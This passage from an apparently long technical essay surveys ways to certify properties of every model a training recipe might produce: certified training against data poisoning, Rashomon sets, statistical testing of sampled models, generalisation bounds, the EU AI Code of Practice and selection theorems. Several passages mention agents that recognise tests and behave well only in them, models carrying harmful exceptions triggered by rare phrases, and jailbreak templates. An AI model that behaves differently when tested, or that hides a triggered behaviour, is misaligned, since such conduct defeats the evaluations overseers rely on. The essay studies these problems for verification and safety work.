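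An AI might still choose among the acceptable answers in a way that causes harm the specification doesn't mention. The proposed remedy is to prove that an answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. When several answers are acceptable, the verifier can limit their number instead. With *k* acceptable answers and the option to decline, the choice carries at most log₂(*k* + 1) bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand possible delivery schedules. An essay has so many acceptable versions that such a limit would rule out almost nothing.

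## Can every network that training might have produced be bounded?

Software around a model can't reliably recognise a harmful essay, so a guarantee about what the model writes has to come from analysing the model itself. Checking one set of weights covers only one member of the family. To cover the rest, a verifier needs to know the reachable parameter set, which contains every set of weights that training could have produced.

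Repeating the training in every possible way is infeasible even for small problems. If ten of the labels in a dataset of 128 examples might be wrong, there are more than 200 trillion ways to choose the ten, and each could lead to a different model. But a single training run can be used to compute a region guaranteed to contain the weights of all these models.

### Training on every version of the data at once

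Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, describe a general way to do this. In ordinary training, each update uses a batch of examples to compute a gradient for every weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight rose. The update then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Abstract Gradient Training does the same calculation with sets of possible values in place of single numbers:

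1. Fix the starting weights, the order of the data, and settings such as the step size.
2. State which changes to the data are possible. For example, someone may alter up to *n* examples slightly, remove up to *n*, or replace up to *n* with anything at all.
3. Begin with a region that contains only the starting weights. At each update, bound every gradient that could arise from any weights in the region and any allowed change to the batch, and work out where the weights could move.
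4. After the last update, check the property for all the weights in the final region.

If someone can replace training examples with anything, a single example could have an arbitrarily large gradient. Training therefore has to cap each example's gradient, and the guarantee covers only networks trained with this cap.

Let 𝒯(*D*) be the set of allowed versions of the dataset *D*, and let *M*(*D*′) be the weights that training on *D*′ produces. A set Θ is a valid parameter bound if

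*M*(*D*′) ∈ Θ for every *D*′ in 𝒯(*D*).

If every set of weights in Θ has a property, then so does every model that training could have returned. Θ usually also contains weights that no allowed dataset would produce, so if the property fails somewhere in Θ, the result is inconclusive.

### One weight, two updates

Take a model that predicts *y* = *wx* with a single weight *w*. The loss is ½(*wx* − *y*)², *w* starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The only training example has *x* = 1 and a label *y* somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The gradient is *w* − *y*, so each update replaces *w* with

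*w* − 0.1(*w* − *y*).

After one update, *w* is 0.1*y*, which lies between 0.09 and 0.11. After two updates, it is 0.19*y*, so the true range is 0.171 to 0.209.

Interval arithmetic keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. At the second update, the lowest possible gradient is 0.09 − 1.1 = −1.01 and the highest is 0.11 − 0.9 = −0.79. The new weight therefore lies between 0.09 + 0.079 = 0.169 and 0.11 + 0.101 = 0.211.

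This range is slightly too wide because *w* appears twice in the update and interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as unrelated. To reach 0.169, *w* would have to be 0.09 in one place and 0.11 in the other.

Even a small excess in the bound can prevent verification. Suppose the model's prediction at *x* = 2 must stay below 0.42. Every reachable model meets this requirement, since the highest prediction is 0.418, but the interval bound only shows that predictions stay below 0.422.

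The excess grows quickly if training continues:

| Updates | True range of *w* | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.171 to 0.209 | 0.169 to 0.211 |
| 10 | 0.586 to 0.716 | 0.492 to 0.811 |
| 20 | 0.791 to 0.966 | 0.306 to 1.451 |
| 50 | 0.895 to 1.094 | −10.6 to 12.6 |

Training moves *w* towards the label from any starting value, so the true range of *w* stabilizes. The interval calculation doesn't capture this effect, and its bound is useless after 50 updates.

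### Why longer training and larger networks make it worse

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, a method that also carries intervals through training, explain why the region never shrinks. Subtracting one interval from another adds their half-widths. If *r* is the half-width of a weight's range, *g* the half-width of its gradient's range and λ the step size, then each update changes *r* to

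*r* + λ*g*.

A wider range of weights usually means a wider range of gradients, so the growth compounds. In the one-weight example, *r* grows by 10 per cent plus 0.01 at every update. The calculation stops converging once the region contains the best weights, because the gradient could then point either way.

Larger networks are also harder to bound tightly. Each layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain signals from the layer before, so the ranges widen as they pass through the network. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) notes that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. Its method also considers the worst *n* changes to the data separately for each weight, although anyone tampering with the data would have to choose the same *n* examples for all the weights. In a network with a thousand weights, one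 corner of the region may therefore correspond to a thousand different datasets, one for each weight. The paper reports that informative bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

### Boxes, polytopes and exact encodings

Interval arithmetic produces a box, with one range per weight and no record of how the weights depend on each other. A polytope, a region with flat faces, can record some of these dependencies as linear inequalities, such as that two weights are never both high. A mixed-integer encoding adds whole-number variables, such as a 0-or-1 variable for whether someone changed a particular training example or whether a ReLU unit is on. This encoding can describe some kinds of training exactly, but solving the resulting problem is NP-hard.

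Linear inequalities are enough to find the exact range for the one-weight model, because a solver can track that the first update gives 0.1*y*. But networks multiply unknown weights by unknown signals, and linear inequalities can only approximate these products.

Sosnin and colleagues compared the methods on a classifier with ten weights, trained on 128 points in 14 updates. They asked how far flipping one label could move each weight. The widths below are totals over all ten weights.

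| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of all 14 updates | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact encoding, one update at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact encoding of all 14 updates together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Only 128 labels could be flipped, so they could also train a model for every case. For each weight, one flip reached the lower limit of the exact encoding and another reached the upper limit. The interval bounds were about 22 times too wide. Solving each update exactly but separately helped much less, because each update started again from a box.

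### What the experiments certified

The larger experiments all used interval methods, which typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

| Data | Part of the model that was bounded | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use, 2 million records | Network with one hidden layer of 50 units | One pass |
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | Linear classifier on 32 features | Three updates |
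| Retinal scans | Final dense layer | Two passes |
| Driving videos | Dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units | Two passes |
| Film reviews, 40,000 texts | Hidden layer of 100 units on top of fixed GPT-2 features | Three updates |

For electricity use, the bounds on the model's error stayed informative even when someone could slightly alter every record in each batch of 10,000. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds.

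The retinal classifier was pretrained without scans of one disease, then its last layer was fine-tuned on a mixture that included them. Sosnin and colleagues measured its certified accuracy, which is the share of test cases that every model in the region is guaranteed to classify correctly. Certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 of the 3,000 new-disease scans in each batch could be mislabelled. If someone could alter the scans at test time, changes of 0.009 to each pixel value were enough to bring certified accuracy below 50 per cent, even with clean training data.

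On the digits, a rival method that trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training in every test, but it took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds. The rival method also replaces the model with a large ensemble, so it can't certify a network that a developer already plans to use.

Lorenz and colleagues tested FullCert on even simpler tasks. They allowed changes to every feature of every training example and to the test inputs. When they trained from scratch, certified accuracy was 75 per cent on a set of points in two interlocking half-circles and 60 per cent on telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Guessing would get about 50 per cent right. The changes were tiny, at most 0.001 per feature for the points and 0.0001 for the digits.

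In another test on the half-circles, certified accuracy rose from 71.5 to 79.0 per cent as the hidden layers grew from 10 to 30 units, then fell to 63.0 per cent at 40. A network needs some capacity to learn the task, but beyond a certain size the looser bounds lower certified accuracy more than the extra capacity raises it.

### Different data, but the same seed

These guarantees cover variation in the data but not in the seed. Chang and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the seed, so a certificate from Abstract Gradient Training would not cover their family of models. The choice of seed also affects how much a method can certify. With changes of up to 0.1 per feature, FullCert's certified accuracy on the half-circles averaged 36.7 per cent over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points.

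The bounds assume that a given dataset always leads to the same weights. Fixing the seed does not guarantee this on ordinary hardware, and Chang and colleagues got different weights when they reran training from a single seed. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that their software doesn't guard against rounding errors, which they expect to be negligible in practice. That is plausible for their small networks, but the reruns suggest that the errors would not be negligible when pretraining a large model.

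In principle, the region could begin with a range of starting weights. Sosnin and colleagues say that their assumptions can be relaxed, but that this makes the calculation slower and the bounds looser. If the weight in the one-weight example can start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the true range after two updates is 0.090 to 0.290, but interval arithmetic gives a wider range of 0.048 to 0.332.

Different seeds can also produce networks that behave the same but have quite different weights, so a box that contains them all can include networks that behave nothing like them. For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two ReLU units, whose weights are *a* and *b*. One seed might end with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and another with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. These two networks behave identically, but even the tightest box around them also contains a network with both weights at 0, which always outputs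 0, and one with both weights at 2, whose output is twice as large as it should be.

### The distance to language models

The film-review classifier has about 77,000 trained weights and takes its features from a fixed GPT-2 model. The largest model that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned has nearly nine million times as many weights. In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend Abstract Gradient Training to train models without revealing individual records. Most of the networks they bound in their language experiments are tiny classifiers on top of a much larger text encoder, including one with 18 parameters. They recommend the approach for compact models or for a small trainable part of a large one, and advise against using it to train deep networks end to end.

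More computing power alone would not close this gap. Language models learn by predicting the next word piece from a vocabulary of many thousands, using a loss called cross-entropy. The exact encoding doesn't cover cross-entropy, and interval bounds are especially loose for it when there are many classes. Pretraining also involves far more updates than any of these experiments, so an interval bound on a whole pretraining run would almost certainly be vacuous.

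More realistically, a developer could fine-tune a small part of a fixed model on data from contributors it doesn't fully trust, and then prove that no small group of them could have changed particular answers.

### Listing every good model

A different way to cover the seed is to ignore how training works and consider every model that fits the data about as well as the best one. Statisticians call this the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define it for a class of models 𝓕 as

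*R*(ε) = {*f* ∈ 𝓕 : obj(*f*) ≤ obj(*f*\*) + ε},

where *f*\* is the best model in the class and obj is its loss on the training data, possibly plus a penalty for complexity. The tolerance ε is usually equivalent to one to three percentage points of accuracy. A guarantee for the whole set covers every seed, data order and processor, as long as training ends within the tolerance.

For small decision trees, a computer can list the whole set. A decision tree sorts each case by yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, that gives the answer. Hsu and colleagues did this with TreeFARMS, a program that Xin and colleagues published in 2022. Suppose the objective is the error rate plus 0.01 for each leaf, the best tree scores 0.20, and the tolerance is 0.02. Every tree in the set then scores at most 0.22, so none can have more than 22 leaves. If the questions also come from a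 fixed list, the number of candidate trees is finite.

The set of trees is still far too large to check one tree at a time, so the search works on unfinished trees and computes a limit on the score that no completion could beat. For example, if two people gave identical answers to all the questions but had different outcomes, every tree must get one of them wrong. If this limit is above 0.22, the search discards all completions of the unfinished tree at once. Different sequences of questions can also lead to the same group of people, and the search needs to analyse each group only once.

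Once the list is complete, a checker can examine every tree on it. Each leaf corresponds to a simple rule, so the check can cover all possible inputs, not just a test set. A lender could check whether every good tree ignores an applicant's sex, or whether all of them give a certain applicant the same answer. If some trees fail, the lender can choose one that passes.

In a similar study of attacks, Hsu and colleagues found all the allowed input changes that made the best tree give wrong answers, then tried the same changes on the other trees. Trees that disagreed with the best one more often on ordinary data tended to resist these changes better. Only some of the good trees resisted the attack, but an organisation that discovered it could switch to one of those.

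### When the data shift

Hsu and colleagues prove that a list of good models remains useful after a small enough shift in the data. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes doesn't. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much the old and new distributions differ. If it is at most ε²/8, every model whose loss is within ε/2 of the best before the shift is within ε of the best afterwards.

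The proof can use Pinsker's inequality, which implies that such a shift changes any model's average loss by at most ε/4. In the worst case, a model's loss rises by ε/4 while the best achievable loss falls by ε/4, so the gap between them widens by ε/2.

A verifier needs the reverse, that every good model after the shift was already on the list. The limit of ε/4 guarantees this too. If every model within ε of the best before the shift has some property, then so does every model within ε/2 of the best after it.

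However, the allowed shift is very small. For a tolerance of 0.02, it can be at most 0.00005 nats, roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 50.5 per cent of the time.

A second theorem covers changes to the dataset. If two datasets of *n* examples differ in at most *K* of them, every model within ε of the best on one is within ε + 2*K*/*n* of the best on the other. To cover any replacement of 1 per cent of the data, a verifier who cares about models within 0.02 of the best can list those within 0.04. Unlike the bounds from Abstract Gradient Training, which addresses the same kind of change, this one doesn't loosen as training gets longer. Hsu and colleagues ran experiments on four datasets with the tolerance widened in this way. More than 80 per cent of the trees remained after they modified 6 per cent of the data, and the sets were nearly identical after they modified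 2 per cent.

### Why this fails for large networks

Nobody can list all the good networks, because weights are continuous and tiny changes to them hardly affect the loss, but a formula can sometimes describe the whole set. In the one-weight model with a label of 1, the loss is within 0.02 of the best exactly when *w* is between 0.8 and 1.2. Linear regression has a similar formula for any number of weights. A deep network's loss has a much more complicated shape, and there is no known formula for the set of good weights. Developers usually can't prove how low the loss could go either, so they don't know where the set's boundary lies.

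Rounding the weights would make the set finite but still unmanageably large. A network with only a thousand weights and two possible values for each has about 10³⁰¹ settings. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, caution against treating hard problems as hopeless, because better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. But even a million-fold speed-up makes little difference with 10³⁰¹ settings. Pruning is also harder, because knowing only a few weights reveals little about how well the network could perform once the rest are chosen.

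Even a perfect description of the Rashomon set might not give a useful guarantee. A large network could match the best one on almost every input but do something harmful when given one rare phrase. It would still belong to the set because its average loss would be nearly the same, so no safety guarantee about that phrase could hold for every member. In a sparse tree, an exception for one rare case usually takes several extra leaves, and the penalty for them can push the tree out of the set. Large networks can contain many such exceptions with almost no increase in loss. Training might almost never produce a network with a harmful exception, but the set includes such networks because membership depends only on the loss.

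## What do tests of some members show about the rest?

To sample a family, developers train several models from one recipe, test them all, and bound the share of future models that would fail. They get a probabilistic guarantee without analysing any model's weights. Each member counts in proportion to how likely training is to produce it, so networks that training would almost never produce hardly affect the result.

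### When every sampled model passes

Let *p* be the share of models from the recipe that would fail the test. If developers train *n* models independently, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A large *p* makes this unlikely, so the developers can rule out every value of *p* for which it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The remaining values satisfy (1 − *p*)^*n* ≥ 0.05, which gives

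*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This bound has 95 per cent confidence, which means that whatever the true *p* is, the method produces a false bound at most 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that this particular recipe has a 95 per cent chance of being within the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible each value of *p* was beforehand.

| Models tested | Upper bound on *p* if all pass | Upper bound on *p* if one fails |
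|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 7.8% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.6% |

For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, so making it ten times tighter takes about ten times as many models.

If one model fails, a bound on *p* is still possible. The developers now rule out values of *p* for which one failure or none would be too unlikely, so the limit solves

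(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05.

With one failure, they need 93 models instead of 59 to lower the bound to 5 per cent. They also have to choose the number in advance. Suppose they train 59, see one failure and then add 34 more, hoping those all pass. This gives them two chances to reach the bound, and if the true share of failures is just over 5 per cent, they will wrongly claim that it is at most 5 per cent about 7.5 per cent of the time. If they change the recipe after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier passes came from a different process.

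Three runs can establish little, as the Greek reasoning models show. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three ends up about 8 points low. Their low run also left out the requested answer line 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the other two. But if we count that run as a failure, one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1.7 to 86 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence at each end. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to reliably detect the largest difference they had seen between recipes, and about 40 to detect a difference half that size, but they lacked the resources for either.

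### What the bound assumes

The sampled models must come from the process that will produce the deployed model. New data, an extra stage of training, or choosing among trained models makes it a different process. Suppose 5 per cent of models fail, and a developer trains ten new ones and releases whichever scores best on a capability benchmark. If failing models score higher than the others, the released model fails whenever any of the ten does, which is 40 per cent of the time.

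The test must also detect the failure. If it catches a share *s* of the failing models, the chance that a sampled model passes is 1 − *sp*, and the bound on *p* must be divided by *s*. With 59 passes and a test that catches half of the failing models, the bound rises from 5 to 10 per cent. With three passes it rises above 100 per cent, which tells us nothing about *p*. For agents that recognise tests and behave well in them, *s* could be close to zero, and more runs would not help.

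A test adapted to one model can be less sensitive on others. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, which are standard ways of wrapping a harmful request. The most effective template stayed the same in only 27 per cent of model pairs after a new pretraining run, compared with 67 per cent after a new post-training seed. A red team that finds the best attack on one model and only repeats it on the others may therefore miss their weaknesses, so it has to search each model equally hard.

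### Fifty copies of one pretraining run

The need to save computing time threatens the independence assumption more than any other. Pretraining took Chang and colleagues about 25 times as much computing time as post-training, so pretraining once and post-training fifty times takes far less computing time than training fifty models from scratch. The fifty models are not independent, though, because they share whatever happened in that pretraining run, and models that share a run fail on nearly the same prompts.

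The variance figures given earlier show how much this matters for the average non-refusal rate. On a scale where the total variance is 100, the pretraining run contributes 32 and the post-training seed 19. One model therefore has a variance of 51 around the average for its recipe. If we average *k* post-training copies of one run, only the second part shrinks:

32 + 19/*k*.

For fifty copies, this is 32.4. Since 51/32.4 is about 1.6, the fifty models count as about 1.6 independent ones, and even infinitely many copies would count as no more than that. The figure is uncertain because the intervals around the variance shares are wide.

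| Design | Worth in independent models | GPU-hours for a 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pretraining run, 50 copies | 1.6 | 2,245 |
| 3 pretraining runs, 1 copy each | 3 | 2,325 |
| 5 pretraining runs, 10 copies each | 7.5 | 5,225 |
| 50 pretraining runs, 1 copy each | 50 | 38,750 |

Three full runs cost about as much as the first design and are worth nearly twice as many models.

The same problem can be worse for a pass-or-fail property. If the pretraining run alone decides whether a model fails, all fifty copies pass or fail together. Fifty passes then give the same bound as a single pass (*n* = 1), that at most 95 per cent of pretraining runs produce failing models.

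However, fifty copies are a good sample of a smaller family. If the developer will base its products on that one pretraining run and change only the post-training seed, the copies are independent draws from the process that will produce those products. If all fifty pass, at most 5.8 per cent of such products would fail.

### A bound for every model

Pretraining a frontier model 59 times to obtain a 5 per cent bound is impractical. The bounds in statistical learning theory rely on sampling situations instead of models. They limit the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model *h*'s average loss on the examples in a dataset, *R̂*(*h*), and its average loss on new examples from the same distribution, *R*(*h*). Suppose the loss is always between 0 and 1.

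For one model chosen before anyone sees the *m* examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap larger than *t* to 2exp(−2*mt*²). Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every model that it might choose. Uniform convergence is the name for a bound of this kind. In a finite class of *N* models, we can add up the chances of a large gap for each model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class then satisfies

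|*R*(*h*) − *R̂*(*h*)| ≤ √((ln *N* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m*).

Because the formula uses the logarithm of *N*, small families need relatively few examples. The robot with 20 open situations had 1,048,576 possible members. With 10,000 random examples and δ = 0.05, the formula bounds the gap at 3 percentage points for all of them at once. But a network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. With 60,000 examples, the formula bounds its gap at about 300, which is vacuous because no gap can exceed 1. Other bounds replace ln *N* with more refined measures of a class's complexity, but *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) notes that these are typically vacuous for modern networks too.

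In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter argued, in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, that the problem can remain even when the class is shrunk to models that training actually produces. In their simplest example, each input has a signal that determines its label, plus random noise in very many dimensions. A linear classifier trained on these inputs partly memorises the noise in its training examples. This does little harm on new inputs because their noise is almost unrelated to the noise it memorised, so the signal determines its answer.

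If we reverse the noise in every training example and leave the signals unchanged, the memorised noise counts against the correct label strongly enough to outweigh the signal, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset was just as likely to be drawn as the original. So for almost any dataset, the class contains a good classifier that does terribly on it, the one trained on the reversed version. A uniform bound has to cover this pair of classifier and dataset, so it must allow a gap of nearly 1, even though every classifier in the class does well on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in neural networks. They object to requiring that the bound cover every member at once, and their argument leaves open whether other methods can bound the gap for the model that training returned.

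### A bound for an average

PAC-Bayes bounds concern the average over a distribution of models. Someone fixes a distribution *P* over models before seeing the data, and may then choose another distribution, *Q*, using the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of *Q* satisfies

E_*Q*[*R*] ≤ E_*Q*[*R̂*] + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*m*/δ)) / 2*m*),

where E_*Q* is the average over models drawn from *Q*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *Q* and *P*. If *P* gives the million robots equal weight and *Q* spreads its weight evenly over half of them, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7. If *Q* picks out one robot, it is ln 1,048,576, or about 13.9, and the bound is then no better than the uniform one.

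This guarantee can be informative for networks with far more weights than training examples, as Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2017 for networks whose weights are drawn at random. But it no longer covers each member. An average error of 1 per cent under *Q* could mean that every model is wrong 1 per cent of the time or that one model in a hundred is always wrong, and the difference matters greatly for safety.

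In practice, *Q* is often a distribution of small random changes around one trained network, so the average over *Q* doesn't show what another seed would have produced. To cover the training recipe, *Q* would have to be the distribution of weights that the recipe produces, and nobody knows how to calculate its divergence from a suitable *P* for a large network.

### Certified regions and generalisation

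In October 2026 Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker combined generalisation bounds with the reachable parameter sets that Abstract Gradient Training computes. They rely on algorithmic stability, the idea that if replacing one training example hardly changes a model's losses, the model can't have learned much that is specific to its training data.

Proving stability for every possible dataset usually takes strong assumptions about the loss and the training algorithm. Certification can instead bound it for the dataset *S* that the developers have. Let ε(*S*) be the largest change in loss that replacing one example of *S* could cause, averaged over new test cases. A small ε(*S*) is not enough on its own, because *S* might be unusually stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also consider other datasets, and discount each by how many examples it would take to turn *S* into it. If *d*(*S*, *S*′)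 is that number and β > 0 sets the strength of the discount, the quantity they need is

*B*(*S*) = the largest value of ε(*S*′) exp(−β*d*(*S*, *S*′)) over all datasets *S*′.

Replacing one example can change *B* by a factor of at most exp(β), so its value on one random dataset is unlikely to be far below its typical value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average generalisation gap over all training datasets of size *m* is at most

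*B*(*S*) exp(β√(*m* ln(1/δ) / 2) + *m*β²/8).

With β = 1/√*m* and δ = 0.05, the second factor is about 3.9, however large the dataset is.

To bound *B*(*S*), they compute the region for up to *k* replaced examples and bound how much the loss can vary within it. A region for a large *k* is also valid for every smaller *k*, so a few calculations are enough. One of these calculations must allow all *m* examples to be replaced. If the loss is unbounded in the resulting region, the guarantee is vacuous.

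The experiments covered two-dimensional points, handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, and hate-speech classifiers on top of fixed language models. The method's bounds were often orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds, and were competitive with numerical estimates, including one that repeatedly came out below the true gap. The language-model experiments trained only a classification head, and the bounds were again looser for deeper models. A smaller bound may mean only that the verifier approximated training better, not that the model generalises better.

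The guarantee limits the average gap over training datasets, with the seed held fixed, but a developer would like to know the gap for the network it has just trained. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a looser bound for that case.

The uniform, PAC-Bayes and certified bounds all assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the data. The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained could satisfy a tight bound on ordinary photographs and still vary widely on pixelated ones. Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, so a rare phrase that barely affects a model's average loss can still work every time they use it. Testing more models doesn't solve this problem, because the test cases may still come from the wrong distribution.

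### When one assessment may stand for another

European regulation already allows some inference from one model to another. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code sets out one way to meet them. The code was published on 10 July 2025 and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which showed no revised version in September 2026. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

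The code lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, lists the conditions the reference model must meet. It must either have been on the market before the code was published, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and had its report received by the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the code assumes for a developer's own models, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

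The developer must then show that the second model meets these conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise than with the reference model.
2. The model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
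3. There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it is higher.

The developer has to leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies in its glossary that a comparison covers a single version of each model, so a fine-tuned variant doesn't qualify merely because the original did.

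The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. Opus's result alone would be very weak statistical evidence about Sonnet, since a pass by one sampled model leaves an upper bound of 95 per cent on the failure rate. But the code also requires evidence about Sonnet itself. If Sonnet is less capable than Opus at everything a weapons project needs, it probably poses no greater risk of that kind, regardless of which jailbreaks work on it.

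The inference is weaker for loss of control, which depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Models with nearly equal benchmark scores can behave differently, and the third condition covers only differences that are known or the developer has reason to suspect. A developer that tests the second model lightly will know of fewer differences. The code's examples of uncertainty are measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. They don't include variation between training runs, though the requirement for a safety margin is broad enough to cover it.

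The weakest references are models released before July 2025, which can qualify without having gone through the code's full assessment. If a reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Several models may rely on the same reference, so one mistaken assessment can leave all of them without support.

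## What can be proved about every sufficiently capable agent?

A sample of trained models supports conclusions only about the process that produced them. A family defined by capability contains every agent that succeeds at a stated range of tasks, including those from secretive developers and those that nobody has built yet.

### Selection theorems

In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the name "selection theorems" for results about such families. A selection theorem derives part of an agent's structure, such as whether it has a model of its surroundings, from its success across a broad class of environments, without assuming a particular design. Evolution, machine-learning training and market competition tend to keep agents that do well, so if all such agents share a certain structure, these processes should produce agents that have it.

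The Kelly criterion is a simple example. In some repeated betting games, the gamblers who end up richest in the long run are those who bet as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their money.

Many of these theorems prove only that an agent without the structure does worse than some other possible agent. Training may never find that better agent and so may keep the worse one. Some of the classic results also assume that the agent has no internal state, but people and many trained models have one.

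More broadly, idealised agents may not resemble real ones at all. Alex_Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, finds it hard to see how experiments could inform this work, since the powerful agents it concerns don't exist yet. An anonymous commenter replied that people and current AI models do exist, and that a theory of agency that explains nothing about them is unlikely to be right about their successors. Another commenter, aysja, pointed out that Turing machines and information theory also came from reasoning about first principles. Those examples show that the approach can work, but we still need evidence for each theorem that real agents meet its conditions.

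### The setting of the world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves a selection theorem with an explicit error bound. The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the current state and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

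A basic goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into a sequence with a fixed order, and the number of basic goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also consist of several sequences joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

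The agent has to be competent at all these goals up to some depth *n*. For every such goal ψ, it must satisfy the regret bound

P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability that any policy achieves ψ).

If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 60 per cent of the time, the agent must succeed at least 54 per cent. The family consists of all agents that meet this bound for a given δ and *n*, whatever their architecture or training. They don't have to be rational in any other sense.

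### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for recovering the transition probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching its first action. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a part with probability *p* on each attempt, and a verifier wants to know *p*. The verifier gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- press a red button, then make ten attempts of which at most *k* succeed;
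- press a blue button, then make ten attempts of which more than *k* succeed.

The robot can always return to the part and try again, so the best chance of achieving each version depends only on *p* and *k*. If *p* is 0.27, the chances are as follows.

| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | Blue |
| 2 | 47% | 53% | Blue |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | Red |
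| 4 | 90% | 10% | Red |

An ideal robot switches to red at *k* = 3, so the verifier estimates *p* as 3/10. A robot with δ = 0.2 may switch at *k* = 2, because 47 is more than 80 per cent of 53, and the estimate is then 2/10. It can't switch any earlier or later without breaking the regret bound, so its competence limits how wrong the estimate can be.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. In general, the estimate *p̂* satisfies

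|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here *n* is the depth of the goals, and a goal with *m* attempts at a transition has depth 2*m* + 1. If *p* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound guarantees an error of at most 5 percentage points at a depth of about 224, and at most one point at about 5,557. The theorem therefore shows little about what an agent knows unless the agent is competent at very long tasks.

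At the other extreme, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no world model. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, and one cannot infer from this how likely the action is to work.

The error bound is loose for rare events, which is a problem for safety. If an action causes an accident with probability 0.001, the bound for δ = 0.1 and a depth of 224 is about 0.003, three times that probability. An agent can therefore belong to the family even if it treats the accident as impossible.

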